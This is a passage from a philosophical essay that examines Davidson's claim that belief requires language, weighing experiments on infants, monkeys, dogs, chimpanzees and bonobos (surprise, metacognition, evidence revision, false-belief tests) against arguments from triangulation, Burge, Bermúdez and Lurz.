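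Wynn's last experiment counts against a simpler explanation of these results, that infants look longer at the number of dolls they saw at the beginning. After one doll joined another behind the screen, infants looked longer at three dolls than at two, although they had seen neither number on the stage before. Later attempts to repeat her findings gave mixed results. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore combined data from 550 infants in 26 groups in *Babies and Math* (2017) and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. So the effect appears to be real but modest, and these infants were months away from their first words.

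Bräuer and Belger tested dogs with a design close to Tinkelpaugh's in *A Ball Is Not a Kong* (2018), using smell instead of sight. They let 48 dogs follow the scent trail of one toy and left a different toy at the end. In the first trial, dogs that found the wrong toy tended to keep searching for the one they had smelled. Völter and Huber measured a bodily reaction, pupil size, in *Dogs' looking times and pupil dilation response reveal expectations about contact causality* (2021). They showed 14 dogs animations in which one ball rolled towards another. Sometimes the first ball hit the second and set it moving, and sometimes it stopped short and the second ball moved anyway. The dogs' pupils were larger when the balls had not touched. Carruthers's mechanism would produce this kind of response, but what a dog expects of rolling balls may be closer to a habit of perception than to a belief about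 where something is.

In her criticism of Davidson, Roskies also cites experiments on monkeys by Marc Hauser, then a psychologist at Harvard, which should be treated with some caution. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had committed research misconduct, including fabricating data in a 2002 paper on rule learning in tamarins, which the journal had already retracted. Hauser neither admitted nor denied the findings. The Office did not name the study most relevant here, a 1996 paper that adapted Wynn's method for rhesus monkeys, using eggplants instead of dolls. Still, the point is safer if it rests on other work. *Expectations about numerical events in four lemur species* (2005), by Santos, Barnes and Mahajan, reported that lemurs that had seen two lemons go behind a screen looked longer at one lemon, or at three, than at two.

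Roskies argues that results like these refute the surprise version of Davidson's argument. If surprise shows that a creature has the concept of belief, then monkeys and infants have that concept without language. Davidson could reply that they are not surprised in his sense. The experiments are consistent with this reply, because longer looking, wider pupils and renewed searching are all signs of simple surprise, and none requires reflective surprise.

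But this answer weakens his argument. If the monkey that refuses the lettuce shows only simple surprise, then a creature can keep track of particular things, notice when they are not as it took them to be, and change its behavior to fit, all without the concept of belief. Davidson wanted surprise to show that such a creature needs that concept. Having separated the two kinds of surprise, he needs a new reason to think that the simple kind isn't enough for having beliefs.

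### Doubting a guess

Perhaps a believer only needs to be able to suspect its errors, not to be surprised by them. Robert Hampton tested something like this in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001). Two monkeys looked at a picture on a touchscreen, waited, and then had to pick it out from several. On most trials, Hampton let them choose whether to take the test after the wait but before the test pictures appeared. On the remaining third, they had to take it. A correct answer earned a favorite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while a monkey that declined the test always got a less attractive food.

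Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the ones they couldn't avoid, so they tended to decline when they would have done badly. They couldn't have been reacting to the difficulty of the test pictures, because they chose before seeing them. When Hampton occasionally left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they usually declined.

Jones and Call (2024) asked a similar question about apes in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups and could then exchange its choice for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees accepted the exchange more often when they had not seen where the food went. They did the same when they never saw the hiding and the researchers varied the number of places the food could be. In two further experiments, the researchers gave the chimpanzees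 information about the cup they had not chosen, and the chimpanzees adjusted their choices accordingly.

An animal that hedges in this way may not be thinking about its own beliefs. It may only have learned from past rewards which response brings a reward in which situation. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, argued that such associative learning explains some of the important results poorly. Hampton's results with monkeys support this view, because the trials with and without a picture looked the same at the moment of choice, and only the monkey's memory differed.

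Another explanation attributes more to the animal, but still not the concept of belief. The psychologists Crystal and Foote report that Carruthers explains such results in first-order terms, as the product of beliefs and desires about the world. He has proposed a mechanism in the brain that, when two plans are too close in strength, stops the animal from acting on the stronger one and prompts it to gather more information. A similar mechanism could make a monkey decline a test when its memory of a picture is faint. The memory's strength would affect what the monkey does without the monkey having to think "my memory is faint".

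Psychologists call such abilities metacognition, a word with two easily confused meanings. It can mean any process that monitors and controls other mental processes, as the gatekeeper does, or it can mean thinking about one's own mental states. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) thinks the word has misled people because its Greek prefix suggests that an animal with metacognition must represent its own beliefs, which would require concepts of mental states such as knowledge. She argues that a simpler, procedural kind of metacognition that needs no such concepts is important.

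The results of experiments on how an animal treats its own beliefs can nearly always be explained without assuming that it has the concept of belief. A chimpanzee that gives up its cup for a smaller prize may be thinking "my belief that the food is here could be false", or it may be thinking "the food could be in the other cup". Both thoughts would lead to the same action. Thinking about a belief and thinking about where the food is lead to different actions only when the belief is somebody else's, which is one reason for the interest in false-belief tests.

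### The stone in the box

The most ambitious experiments so far on how animals handle their own beliefs test how they respond to evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about where food was. A weak clue might be the sound of something moving in a shaken box, and a strong one a direct view of the food (404 Media, *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*). The chimpanzees chose a box, received a clue pointing to the other one and could then choose again.

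The animals kept their first choice when the new clue was weaker than the old one and changed it when the new clue was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted. They were therefore not simply following the latest clue or sticking to their first choice.

A later experiment in the study is more important for Davidson's argument. According to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, chimpanzees heard something rattle in one box and chose it, expecting food. The experimenter then pulled a stone out of the box. The stone explained the rattle and so took away their reason for choosing that box, but it didn't show that the box had no food or that the other box had some. The chimpanzees tended to switch to the other box. They switched less when the experimenter pulled out a leaf, which could not have made the noise, so they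 weren't just reacting to the removal of an object.

Hanna Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness to reasons means being aware of why one holds a belief, and that changing one's mind when the reason fails is evidence of it. In the abstract of their paper, Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence within a reflective process". Scientific American contrasts such reflection with the unreflective way an amoeba follows chemical signals to food.

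The chimpanzees are plainly doing something the amoeba isn't, but a creature can do more than an amoeba without thinking about its beliefs. A chimpanzee could get from the rattle to the other box by thinking only about boxes, stones and noises. It could start from the thought that something rattled, so there may be food in this box. When it learns that the stone made the rattle, it could conclude that nothing now favors this box and the other one is worth a try. To reason like this, the animal must remember the connection between the rattle and the food, or the stone would make no difference to it. That is a more impressive ability than sensitivity to a conflict, because the stone doesn't contradict the belief that there is food in the box. Still, the chimpanzee has to reassess only the rattle, which it can do without thinking about a belief.

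Other animals have done less well on a related task. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues tested dogs, pigs and two-year-old children with two human informants. One always indicated where a reward was, and the other was right only half the time. After enough experience, subjects who understood the difference should have trusted the unreliable informant less, even when both informants switched to a new signal. Neither the animals nor the children did. Adults do respond selectively, depending on the strength of the evidence against an informant, according to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*.

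A pig could fail one such task for many reasons, such as poor memory for people, so a failure is weak evidence about whether pigs have beliefs. But two-year-olds also fail, and they can already talk and tell us that the ball is under the bed. Anyone who thinks having beliefs requires the ability to judge a source of evidence has to explain how these children can have beliefs.

A defender of Davidson should reject Schleihauf's interpretation of the chimpanzees. If chimpanzees reflect on their beliefs, they have the concept of belief without having a language, and the next step of Davidson's argument fails. The defender can instead agree with Carruthers that these animals consider only the world, not their own beliefs, and then insist that without the concept of belief this isn't really thinking. Davidson prepared this answer in "Rational Animals", where he denied that success in learning and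 telling things apart shows command of "the contrast between what is believed and what is the case". Fellows likewise allowed that creatures without language process information, in states that fall short of belief.

No experiment of this sort can refute that answer, since it concerns what deserves to be called a belief. But the states that supposedly fall short of belief represent where the food is, and they can be wrong. The animal revises them in response to stronger evidence but not weaker evidence, and gives them up when the reason for them disappears. In a person, we would explain all of this by what she believes, without asking whether she had thought about her beliefs. The defender needs to name something that beliefs do and these states cannot, and surprise has not turned out to be such a thing. Davidson's remaining candidate is the idea of objective truth, the idea that the world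 is as it is whatever anyone believes about it. He thought that only creatures who talk to each other could have this idea.

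## Does the concept of belief require language?

Davidson held that only a creature with the concept of belief can believe anything. Even if he was right, an animal might have that concept without being able to speak, so he needed a further argument to rule this out. In "Rational Animals" he spent little more than a page on it, and put the word "argument" in quotation marks. Critics have mostly attacked his first claim, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy found comparatively little published criticism of the further argument.

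### From belief to objective truth

In *Externalisms*, Davidson called our beliefs objective, meaning that their truth, with few exceptions, depends on matters independent of us, not that they are unprejudiced. Anyone with the concept of belief understands this dependence, and so has what Davidson called the concept of objective truth.

As Roskies reads Davidson, having the concept of belief requires only understanding that things can differ from how one believes them to be. She points out that if it required a logician's theory of truth, people who never study philosophy would have no beliefs.

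His argument that this understanding comes from language runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand what someone says, a listener must be able to think about the same things as the speaker. Even to disagree with her, he must consider the same proposition.
2. So each must think, correctly, that the other has the idea of a world they share, which both can have beliefs about.
3. The idea of a shared world is the idea of an objective world, so anyone who communicates in language has the concept of objective truth.

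At most, this shows that language is enough for having the concept of belief, but Davidson needed to show that nothing else is enough. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he wrote, and added that he had no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept.

In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, Verheggen (2018) argues that Davidson's work on triangulation vindicates his view that having a language requires having the concept of objectivity. If she is right, every speaker has the concept. But the case against animal belief depends on the converse, that only speakers have the concept, and this doesn't follow.

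Davidson offered an analogy instead of a proof. If he were bolted to the earth, he could tell the direction of many things but not their distance. Someone who can move about can sight a tree from two places, then use the two angles and the length of the base line between those places to work out how far away it is. Davidson thought that our sense of objectivity comes from another sort of triangulation, which requires two creatures that respond to the same object, with the language between them as the base line.

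But a surveyor can take both sightings herself by walking from one end of the line to the other. If the analogy holds, a single creature might get the idea of an independent world by comparing what it earlier took to be the case with what it finds now. Davidson therefore had to explain why the second viewpoint must belong to someone else.

### Two observers and a lion

Davidson gave his fullest explanation in "What Thought Requires". He began with an octopus trained to react in one way to the letter V and in another way to W. If it reacts to a V as it was taught to react to a W, its trainers will say it has made a mistake. Davidson asked what entitles them to say so. The octopus has departed from their idea of which shapes are alike, but it never adopted that idea, and any reaction fits some way of grouping shapes. He concluded that a creature has a concept only if it can recognize for itself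 that it has made an error. To do that, it needs a standard to check its reactions against, and he held, following Wittgenstein, that only other individuals can provide one.

He then imagined two individuals who each hide behind a tree when they spot a lion. Each can see the other hide, so each can connect the lion with the other's reaction. If this happens repeatedly, one may come to hide when he sees the other hide, even if he hasn't seen a lion himself. One day both see the same lion, but the light is poor or a tree is in the way, and one of them mistakenly reacts as he normally does to a gazelle.

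A solitary animal in his place would only have reacted to a shape in the grass. Here two individuals react to the same thing in conflicting ways, and each can notice both reactions. Davidson said that this triangulation makes room for error, though the conflict doesn't show which of them is wrong. He admitted that his "little skit" could not explain how either observer comes to grasp the idea of error, but said it suggests "necessary (though certainly not sufficient) conditions" for having concepts.

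The story doesn't support even the word "necessary". It describes one situation in which the idea of error could arise, but doesn't show whether the idea could arise in others.

### Which cause is the thought about?

Davidson also wanted triangulation to explain why a thought is about one thing and not another. He held that the simplest beliefs are about whatever causes them, but any belief has a long chain of causes. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* illustrates this with someone watching television. The causes include the set, the cable junction box at the edge of the yard, the television station, events in the Middle East, the formation of the solar system and the Big Bang. When someone sees a lion and believes that a lion is there, the causes include the lion, the light it reflects and the firing of nerve cells, so something has to make the belief about the lion and not about the light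 or the nerve cells.

The philosopher Tyler Burge had an answer that involved only one creature. In 1986 he argued that a perceptual belief is about its usual or normal cause, in this case a lion. Davidson objected that certain patterns of light and of nerve firings are equally usual causes. Burge replied that we can't say what those patterns have in common except that lions cause them. Davidson thought this showed only that we happen to have one concept for lions and none for the patterns. He said that an account of how creatures come to have concepts can't begin by assuming ours.

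Davidson thought a second observer solved the problem. When two individuals watch a lion, the nearest common cause of their reactions is the lion, because each has different nerve firings and receives different light.

Davidson's triangulation works well as an account of how an interpreter who already has concepts comes to understand a stranger, but less well as an account of where concepts come from. To find the common cause of two similar reactions, someone has to count the reactions as similar. Davidson acknowledged this, writing that our concepts make the responses similar and that it takes another creature enough like the first to see the similarity. So he too relied on the classifications of an observer who already has concepts, which is what he criticized Burge for doing.

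Davidson's starting point, that the simplest beliefs are about their causes, also needs support. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces it to radical interpretation, where the interpreter has to assume that a stranger's simplest beliefs are about the things that cause them. But Ellis points out that this is a fact about how to discover what people believe, and need not be what gives beliefs their content. To connect the two, Davidson had to assume that for every thinker, some possible interpreter could work out its beliefs from everything it would do.

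Ellis sees no obvious reason to accept this assumption. He imagines a man who would die to prevent anyone from discovering his thoughts. Such a man seems possible, and perhaps no interpreter could find him out. Davidson might defend his assumption by saying that only speakers have thoughts and that speech is by nature open to interpretation. But triangulation was supposed to help establish that only speakers have thoughts, so he would be arguing in a circle.

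### Burge on perception

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argued that the perception of many animals is about an objective world, even without language or companions. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he built his case on perceptual constancies, which are capacities to perceive something as the same although the stimulation it produces varies. A plate looks round from above and from the side, though its image on the retina changes shape. A cat running away doesn't seem to shrink.

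The light reaching an eye could always have come from many different arrangements of objects. The visual system arrives at one of them through automatic processes that the animal neither carries out nor knows about. Scientists can work out what a perception represents by considering what the animal needs to do, such as eat, find its way, mate and escape. A gazelle needs to escape from lions, which is a reason to say that its perception represents a lion rather than a pattern of nerve firings. This reasoning doesn't require a second observer. It also answers much of Davidson's objection to Burge's earlier proposal, because it relies on the gazelle's needs and way of life rather than on which concepts people happen to have.

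On this account, an animal can be wrong without anyone there to disagree with it. Its perception is inaccurate if it represents a predator where there is none. Burge distinguishes this from practical failure. False alarms might help an animal survive by making it stronger and more agile, but they would still be false. Davidson's octopus example raised the worry that every standard of error comes from outside the animal. Burge replies that perception has its own standard, which is whether things are as the animal perceives them to be.

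Burge accused Davidson of demanding far too much intellect of perceivers by requiring them to have the concept of objectivity before they could represent any object. The reviewer agrees, but thinks Burge misrepresents triangulation by saying it requires speakers to be in actual conversation. Davidson had described triangulation as a "prelinguistic, precognitive situation" on which both thought and language depend.

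Burge holds that perception is not propositional and needs no concepts, so his account doesn't show that a gazelle has beliefs, let alone the concept of belief. Davidson could accept most of what Burge says about vision and still insist that thinking requires more. But if seeing a lion is already about the lion, then a belief that arises from seeing it can be about the lion for the same reason. Davidson can then no longer argue that thinkers need other thinkers to settle what their thoughts are about, so he has to show that they need them to get the idea of error.

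### Could a solitary creature discover its mistakes?

Ludwig supplies a premise that Davidson never stated. He suggests that we can credit a creature with the concept of error only if the creature would have some use for it. Interpreters do have a use for it. Suppose a traveller in a desert says "There's water over there" and sets off towards a mirage. A companion could conclude that "water" means something else in the traveller's language, but supposing that the traveller is mistaken makes better sense of what he says and does. For Davidson's argument to succeed, the concept of error must have no use outside this kind of interpretation.

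Ludwig doubts this. The concept would be just as useful to someone correcting her own past beliefs in the light of new evidence, or explaining why Rover is barking up the wrong tree, which doesn't require Rover to speak. Ludwig also questions whether having a concept requires real occasions for using it correctly, since it might be enough for a creature to have reason to think that there are some. And he thinks the argument could at most show that a creature with the concept of error must be capable of communicating with others, whereas Davidson required actual communication.

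Arthur, the superdog who grew up alone, is a good test of whether the concept of belief requires language. Even if he didn't need to think about his beliefs to soften the shiny metal, the thought that he had been wrong about metals would have been useful to him. Davidson would have to say that Arthur could never have that thought, however ingenious he was, because he had never communicated with anyone.

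A single animal can reproduce much of the structure of the lion scene. A dog sees a man in an unfamiliar hat at the gate and barks, then catches his scent and runs up to him, wagging its tail. Its eyes and nose have led to different reactions, and the man is the nearest cause common to both. Davidson would say that the dog has only had two reactions in a row and has no idea that the first was wrong. That may be true. But the two individuals behind the trees have also only had two reactions, and Davidson agreed that this doesn't give either of them the idea of error, so adding a second creature isn't enough to supply that idea.

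### What does speech add?

Davidson thought that language makes it possible to distinguish misapplying a concept from correctly applying a different one. He described a learner who looks at a bull and says "That's a cow." She may be misapplying the concept of a cow, or correctly applying a concept that covers both cows and bulls. Her teacher would not have said "cow", but that doesn't show which concept she has, because her usage would differ from his either way. If she accepts "That's an udder" in front of cows and usually rejects it in front of bulls, her use of the two sentences together provides a clue to which concept she is applying.

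Davidson thought the decisive step comes when a child learns to explain errors, for example by saying that a man in the distance only seems small, or "I thought it was an oasis." In an earlier essay, he wrote that when small children first speak, they find that adults reward them for making the right sounds, but they don't yet distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

Many children may well come to understand error by talking about it, and Ellis grants that people could plausibly get the concept this way. But Davidson gave little reason to think that no creature could get it another way, and Ellis mentions that it might be innate. The fact that interpreters need the concept doesn't support Davidson's argument either, since they could have had it before they began to interpret anyone.

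Roskies objects that triangulation doesn't require speech, and that acting together or communicating without words might serve as well. For example, two animals might be hunting together when one springs at a shape in the grass and the other holds back. The shape turns out to be a log. Both animals have responded to the same thing, each has seen the other's response, and what happens next shows which response was right. If the first animal springs at logs only in poor light, that is evidence that it mistakes them for prey rather than treating logs and prey as one kind of thing. Its behavior in different conditions provides the kind of evidence that the sentence about udders provided in the learner's case.

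Davidson could reply that such experience only changes how the animal behaves, without giving it the understanding that it was wrong. But the same is true of much early speech. When a father says "No, that's a bull", his daughter could just learn to make a different sound next time. At some point she comes to understand that she had made a mistake. Davidson didn't explain how this happens, so he had no grounds for ruling out that it could happen through joint action.

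Davidson tried to work back from adult conversation to the beginnings of thought. In his example, a learner points to a bird and asks what it is, and a friend answers, "A cormorant." Davidson says it takes two people to fix what they are talking about and to provide a test of whether the learner has it right. He infers that the same must have been true when the learner first acquired the idea of objectivity, and concludes, "The possibility of thought comes with company." But he also says that both people in this example already know what it is for a belief to be true or false. The learner needs her friend to tell her which word and concept to connect with the bird. It doesn't follow that she once needed someone to teach her that birds exist whatever she thinks about them.

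Roskies's other objection is that triangulation can't be the source of the idea of an external world. She argues that I must already take another creature to be part of the external world before its reactions can give me a standard. If the creature is only part of how things seem to me, its disagreement is no evidence that I am wrong.

The lion scene suggests a partial answer. At first, neither individual has to think of the other as real. Each can respond to the other's hiding as he would to any other sign of a lion. This avoids assuming the idea of objectivity at the start, but it makes it harder to see how the idea arises. Birds' alarm calls are also signs of a lion, and an animal can learn to rely on them without thinking that the birds might be wrong. A second observer gives me more than the birds do only if I can think of his view of the lion as different from mine, and by then I already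 have something very close to the concept of belief.

### Attributing beliefs without justification

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another reason why Davidson might have thought triangulation requires language. To compare my beliefs with yours, I have to attribute beliefs to you. On the Encyclopedia's reading, Davidson relied on his arguments from intensionality and holism to show that only someone with a language can attribute beliefs.

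The philosopher Robert Lurz objected in 1998 that those arguments show at most that we are not justified in attributing beliefs to speechless animals. They don't show that we can't, and in fact we do it all the time. If people can attribute beliefs to a dog by watching how it behaves, these arguments don't rule out that an ape could do the same. The ape's attributions might be unjustified, but triangulation requires only that it make them.

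A defender of Davidson could say that when people watch a dog, they use a concept they learned by talking to one another, and that the ape has no such concept. That may be true, but the argument was supposed to establish it. The defender could also say that unjustified attributions are too unreliable to serve as a standard for anything. But Davidson conceded that we can explain and sometimes predict what animals do by attributing beliefs to them. An ape that did this with its rivals as well as Malcolm did with the dog would often be right about what they were going to do. Lurz's objection therefore defeats this argument from triangulation to language, though it gives no reason to think that any ape attributes beliefs.

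### Do thoughts about thoughts need sentences?

Bermúdez agrees with Davidson that the concept of belief requires language, but he thinks animals have beliefs, which he works out from the actions that would satisfy their desires. On his view, Malcolm's dog can believe that the cat is up the oak without being able to think about that belief or anyone else's. He therefore accepts step 3 of Davidson's main argument but rejects step 2.

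Bermúdez's reason, as the Encyclopedia explains it, is that nobody can think about a thought without holding it in mind, and that the only way to do this is to say, write or bring to mind a sentence that expresses it. This argument does not depend on triangulation. Someone who wonders whether "The house is empty" follows from "All the guests have left" can compare the two sentences and notice that the host may still be there. Without sentences, it is hard to see what she would be comparing. Bermúdez thinks that many kinds of reasoning involve thinking about thoughts, including reasoning about what is possible and about what other people believe. He concludes that animals can reason only about observable states of affairs.

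The view is most convincing for logical reasoning like this and less so for simple beliefs about where things are. To think that Rover believes the cat is in the oak, a person has to represent the cat in the oak and connect that situation with Rover. A mental image of the cat among the branches might be enough.

Bermúdez also says that thinking about thoughts requires not only words but the ability to think about words. When a woman thinks, "He thinks the shop is still open," she uses the words "the shop is still open" to specify what her husband believes, but she is thinking about him and the shop, not about the words.

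Lurz criticized Bermúdez's argument in 2007. Roskies reports Lurz's later suggestion that monkeys may attribute to others states with propositional contents, which help them tell what the others are motivated to do, without regarding those states as aimed at objective truth. A monkey might, for instance, take a rival to be in a state that will send it behind a rock for food, without asking whether the rival is right that there is food there. If that is possible, an animal can think about another's attitudes without having the idea of objective truth. Davidson would deny that such a monkey has the concept of belief, because it ignores whether the rival is right. He could not so easily deny this of an animal that knows the food has gone and still expects its rival to look behind the rock. If an animal that had never learned a word could do that, Bermúdez would have to explain how it thinks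 about the rival's belief without a sentence to express it.

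## Do creatures without language understand what others believe?

Psychologists have tested whether animals and infants understand belief by watching how they respond to someone who has missed an important event. The standard for success depends on what the concept of belief involves, and Roskies distinguishes three readings of Davidson's phrase "the concept of belief". On the robust reading, a creature must be able to attribute to others a representation of the world that may be wrong, and to recognize the circumstances in which people go wrong. On the intermediate reading, it must be able to attribute to itself and others states that represent the world, but need not meet every condition of the robust reading. On the minimal reading, which Roskies calls deflationary, it only has to understand that the world may differ from how one takes it to be.

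Roskies thinks Davidson meant the minimal reading, and she argues that creatures without language satisfy it, citing infants' surprise as evidence. The other two readings require thinking about someone else's mind, so testing them requires different experiments.

### Talking toddlers who fail the test

Researchers usually test for the robust concept with a false-belief task. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a classic version, the Sally-Anne task. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and leave. While Sally is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. An experimenter then asks the child where Sally will think the marble is. The right answer is the basket, but children younger than about four tend to choose the box, where they know it is.

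Roskies uses this result to set up a dilemma for Davidson. Two-year-olds can already talk, so it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If they fail the Sally-Anne task because they lack the concept of belief, then beliefs don't require that concept, and step 2 of Davidson's main argument is false. But some psychologists say that infants already understand false beliefs, and that the classic task is too demanding to show this. If they are right, the concept of belief comes before language, and step 3 is false.

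Roskies doesn't consider one reply that a defender of Davidson could give. In the Sally-Anne task, a child has to follow a story, understand a question and hold back what she knows about the marble, so she might have the concept of belief and still give the wrong answer. The defender can accept this and still deny that infants have the concept. Children would then acquire it in their first years of conversation, some time before they can pass the task, which is roughly what Davidson would expect. To rule this out, his critics need positive evidence that creatures without language understand mistakes.

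### What others can see and know

Chimpanzees did badly in many early laboratory tests that required them to cooperate with people, such as using a pointing gesture to find food. But fieldworkers had reported what looked like deception among wild primates, often when the animals were competing. According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), this contrast led researchers to test chimpanzees in contests over food.

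In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) made a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. (Roskies mistakenly calls the animals rhesus monkeys.) The dominants got nearly all the food that they could easily see and reach, but the subordinates did quite well when one of the pieces was visible only to them. The subordinates could have done this by watching where the dominant went and taking the other piece, so in some of the experiments the researchers gave the subordinate a small head start, making it choose before they released the dominant. It still preferred the food that the dominant couldn't see.

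In a second series of experiments, reported in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) varied what the dominant chimpanzee had seen earlier. According to Hare's later summary (2006), subordinates were more likely to approach food behind a barrier if the dominant had not watched someone hide it there.

Roskies thinks such results refute step 3 if having the concept of belief only means attributing states with some content to others. But beliefs can be false, which matters to Davidson and sets believing apart from seeing and knowing. Someone can believe, but not know, that the food is behind the barrier when it isn't. A chimpanzee that takes account of what its rival hasn't seen treats the rival as uninformed rather than mistaken. Kaminski and colleagues make the same distinction in the title of the paper on their own experiments, "Chimpanzees know what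 others know, but not what they believe."

More recently, Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, returned to cooperation. A bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of several cups, and got the food if a human partner found it. On some trials the partner saw where the food was hidden, and on others he didn't. The researchers had predicted that the bonobos would point more often and more quickly when he hadn't seen, and they did. According to a news item reposted in Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't*, they pointed about 1.5 seconds sooner and on about 20 per cent more trials, over 24 trials of each kind.

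The study had only three bonobos. Catherine Crockford, a primate researcher at the CNRS in Lyon, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them communicated more to the ignorant partner. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offered a simpler explanation. In the practice trials, the bonobos had learned that a partner who saw the food being hidden would give it to them whether or not they pointed. They may have pointed less in the knowledge trials because these resembled the practice trials, without considering what the partner knew. Other critics have asked whether bonobos would be surprised if an ignorant person found a reward on the first try among fifty hiding places. Such surprise would be hard to explain by practice with cups.

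Even if Townrow and Krupenye are right that their bonobos understand when a partner is ignorant, this doesn't show that the bonobos understand when a partner is mistaken. Davidson could therefore accept the result and still deny that bonobos have the concept of belief.

### Apes and a mistaken man

Roskies wrote in 2015 that there was no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs to others, as opposed to attributing seeing or knowing. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues reported the first time apes passed a false-belief test. They showed short videos to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and used an eye tracker to record where the animals looked.

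In one video, a man watches somebody in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away fetching a stick from behind a door, King Kong moves to the other haystack and then runs off. The man comes back and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks. The apes have already seen practice videos in which he hits whichever haystack King Kong is in. Apes tend to look at the place where they expect something to happen before it happens, so the researchers recorded which haystack each ape looked at first.

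King Kong leaves the scene so that the apes have no reason of their own to look at either haystack. In another version, the man sees King Kong change haystacks but doesn't see him leave, so the man should go to the last hiding place instead of the first. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would do well in only one version.

Of the 40 apes that saw the haystack videos, 30 looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he had last seen King Kong. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. In a second experiment, the man reached towards two boxes for a stone that King Kong had stolen. Of the 22 apes that looked at a box, 17 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the stone to be, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The combined results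 of the 29 apes that took part in both experiments showed a clear preference for the place where the man believed he would find what he was looking for (p = 0.001). When the researchers showed the apes the haystack videos again with the two versions switched, the preference weakened to 19 to 12, which could easily be chance.

Twelve people who watched only the man's approach or his reach could not tell which side he was going to choose, so his movements didn't reveal the answer.

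The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that ordinary processes of attention and memory could explain such results. She suggested that infants in an earlier study with the same design had overlooked the object's movements while the agent wasn't attending, so they imagined the object in its old place and looked there themselves, without attributing anything to the agent. Krupenye and colleagues checked their recordings and found that the apes had followed King Kong's movements closely. Heyes extended her criticism to the ape study in 2017, and Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) answered with a control experiment using an inanimate object, which indicated that the kind of general cues she had in mind were not guiding the apes.

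Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the apes know that agents search for things where they last saw them. An ape could learn this rule about behavior by watching others and apply it to the man without considering what he believes. Krupenye and colleagues conceded that the rule could, in principle, explain success in any false-belief test in which an object is moved.

### Seeing through the barrier

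Heyes had already proposed a way to test such explanations in 1998. The subject first learns something about seeing from its own experience, and the experimenter then checks whether it applies this to someone else. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues added this step to the false-belief test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). They introduced 23 apes to an opaque cloth barrier and 24 to a see-through one. The two barriers looked identical from a distance, and an ape could tell which kind it was only from up close.

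All the apes then watched the same video. The man watches King Kong put an object in a box, then hides behind the barrier. King Kong moves the object to a second box and then takes it away, and the man comes out and reaches towards the two boxes. He should expect the object to be in the first box if the barrier is opaque, but he knows it has gone if he can see through the barrier. His behavior is the same either way, so the apes can't use a rule about his behavior to predict what he will do next unless they also consider whether he could see.

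Of the 30 apes that looked at the boxes during his reach, 13 knew the barrier as opaque and 17 had seen through it. The two groups' first looks did not differ. Over the whole six seconds, however, the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box than at the second, while the others showed no preference. This difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033), but the result needs repeating because there were so few animals and their first looks did not differ. Dogs failed a comparable test, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

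Someone who favors behavior rules can revise the rule and say that the apes may have learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, and expect agents to search where they last had a clear view of the object. Kano and colleagues admit that their experiment doesn't exclude this. But the apes would have to apply this rule to barriers they have never seen anyone else use, and work out from their own experience what another individual could see. Each of these requirements brings the rule closer to an understanding of what the agent has seen.

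Apes' success doesn't seem to be limited to tests that measure where they look, although they had repeatedly failed tests in which they had to choose food based on someone else's false belief. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) reported that apes helped a person differently depending on whether the person's belief about an object's location was true or false. The evidence on monkeys is more mixed. In two early looking tests, they succeeded when the person's belief was true and failed when it was false, but a later version of the test had a positive result.

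### Is it belief that the apes track?

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly have proposed an ability that falls between following a behavior rule and having a full concept of belief. On their account, as Kano and colleagues summarize it, humans have a quick but inflexible system for following other minds from infancy, and adults also have a slower one that deals with propositional attitudes. The quick system records which objects have been in someone's field of view and where that person last encountered each of them. Butterfill and Apperly call this record a registration, and the ability to use it a minimal theory of mind. In the haystack video, an ape with this ability would link the man, King Kong and the first haystack in such a record. The record would stay the same while the man was behind the door, so the ape would expect him to go to the first haystack.

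A registration can be out of date much as a belief can be false, so registrations predict most of what people do in change-of-place tests. They give the wrong prediction when someone is mistaken about what a thing is. Suppose a ball is red on one side and blue on the other. A woman sees the red side as the ball rolls into the left-hand box, then the blue side as it rolls out and into the right-hand box. If she thinks there are two balls, she will look for the red one on the left. A system that records only objects and places has a record of one ball, last seen going to the right, so it predicts that she will look on the right.

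Registration links a person to an object and a place, however the person thinks of the object, so it doesn't capture intensionality. By the test Davidson applied to belief reports, an ape that tracked only registrations would not be attributing beliefs. The ape experiments test only mistakes about where something is, so they don't show which system the apes use. Kano and colleagues say that finding out would require a test with mistakes about identity.

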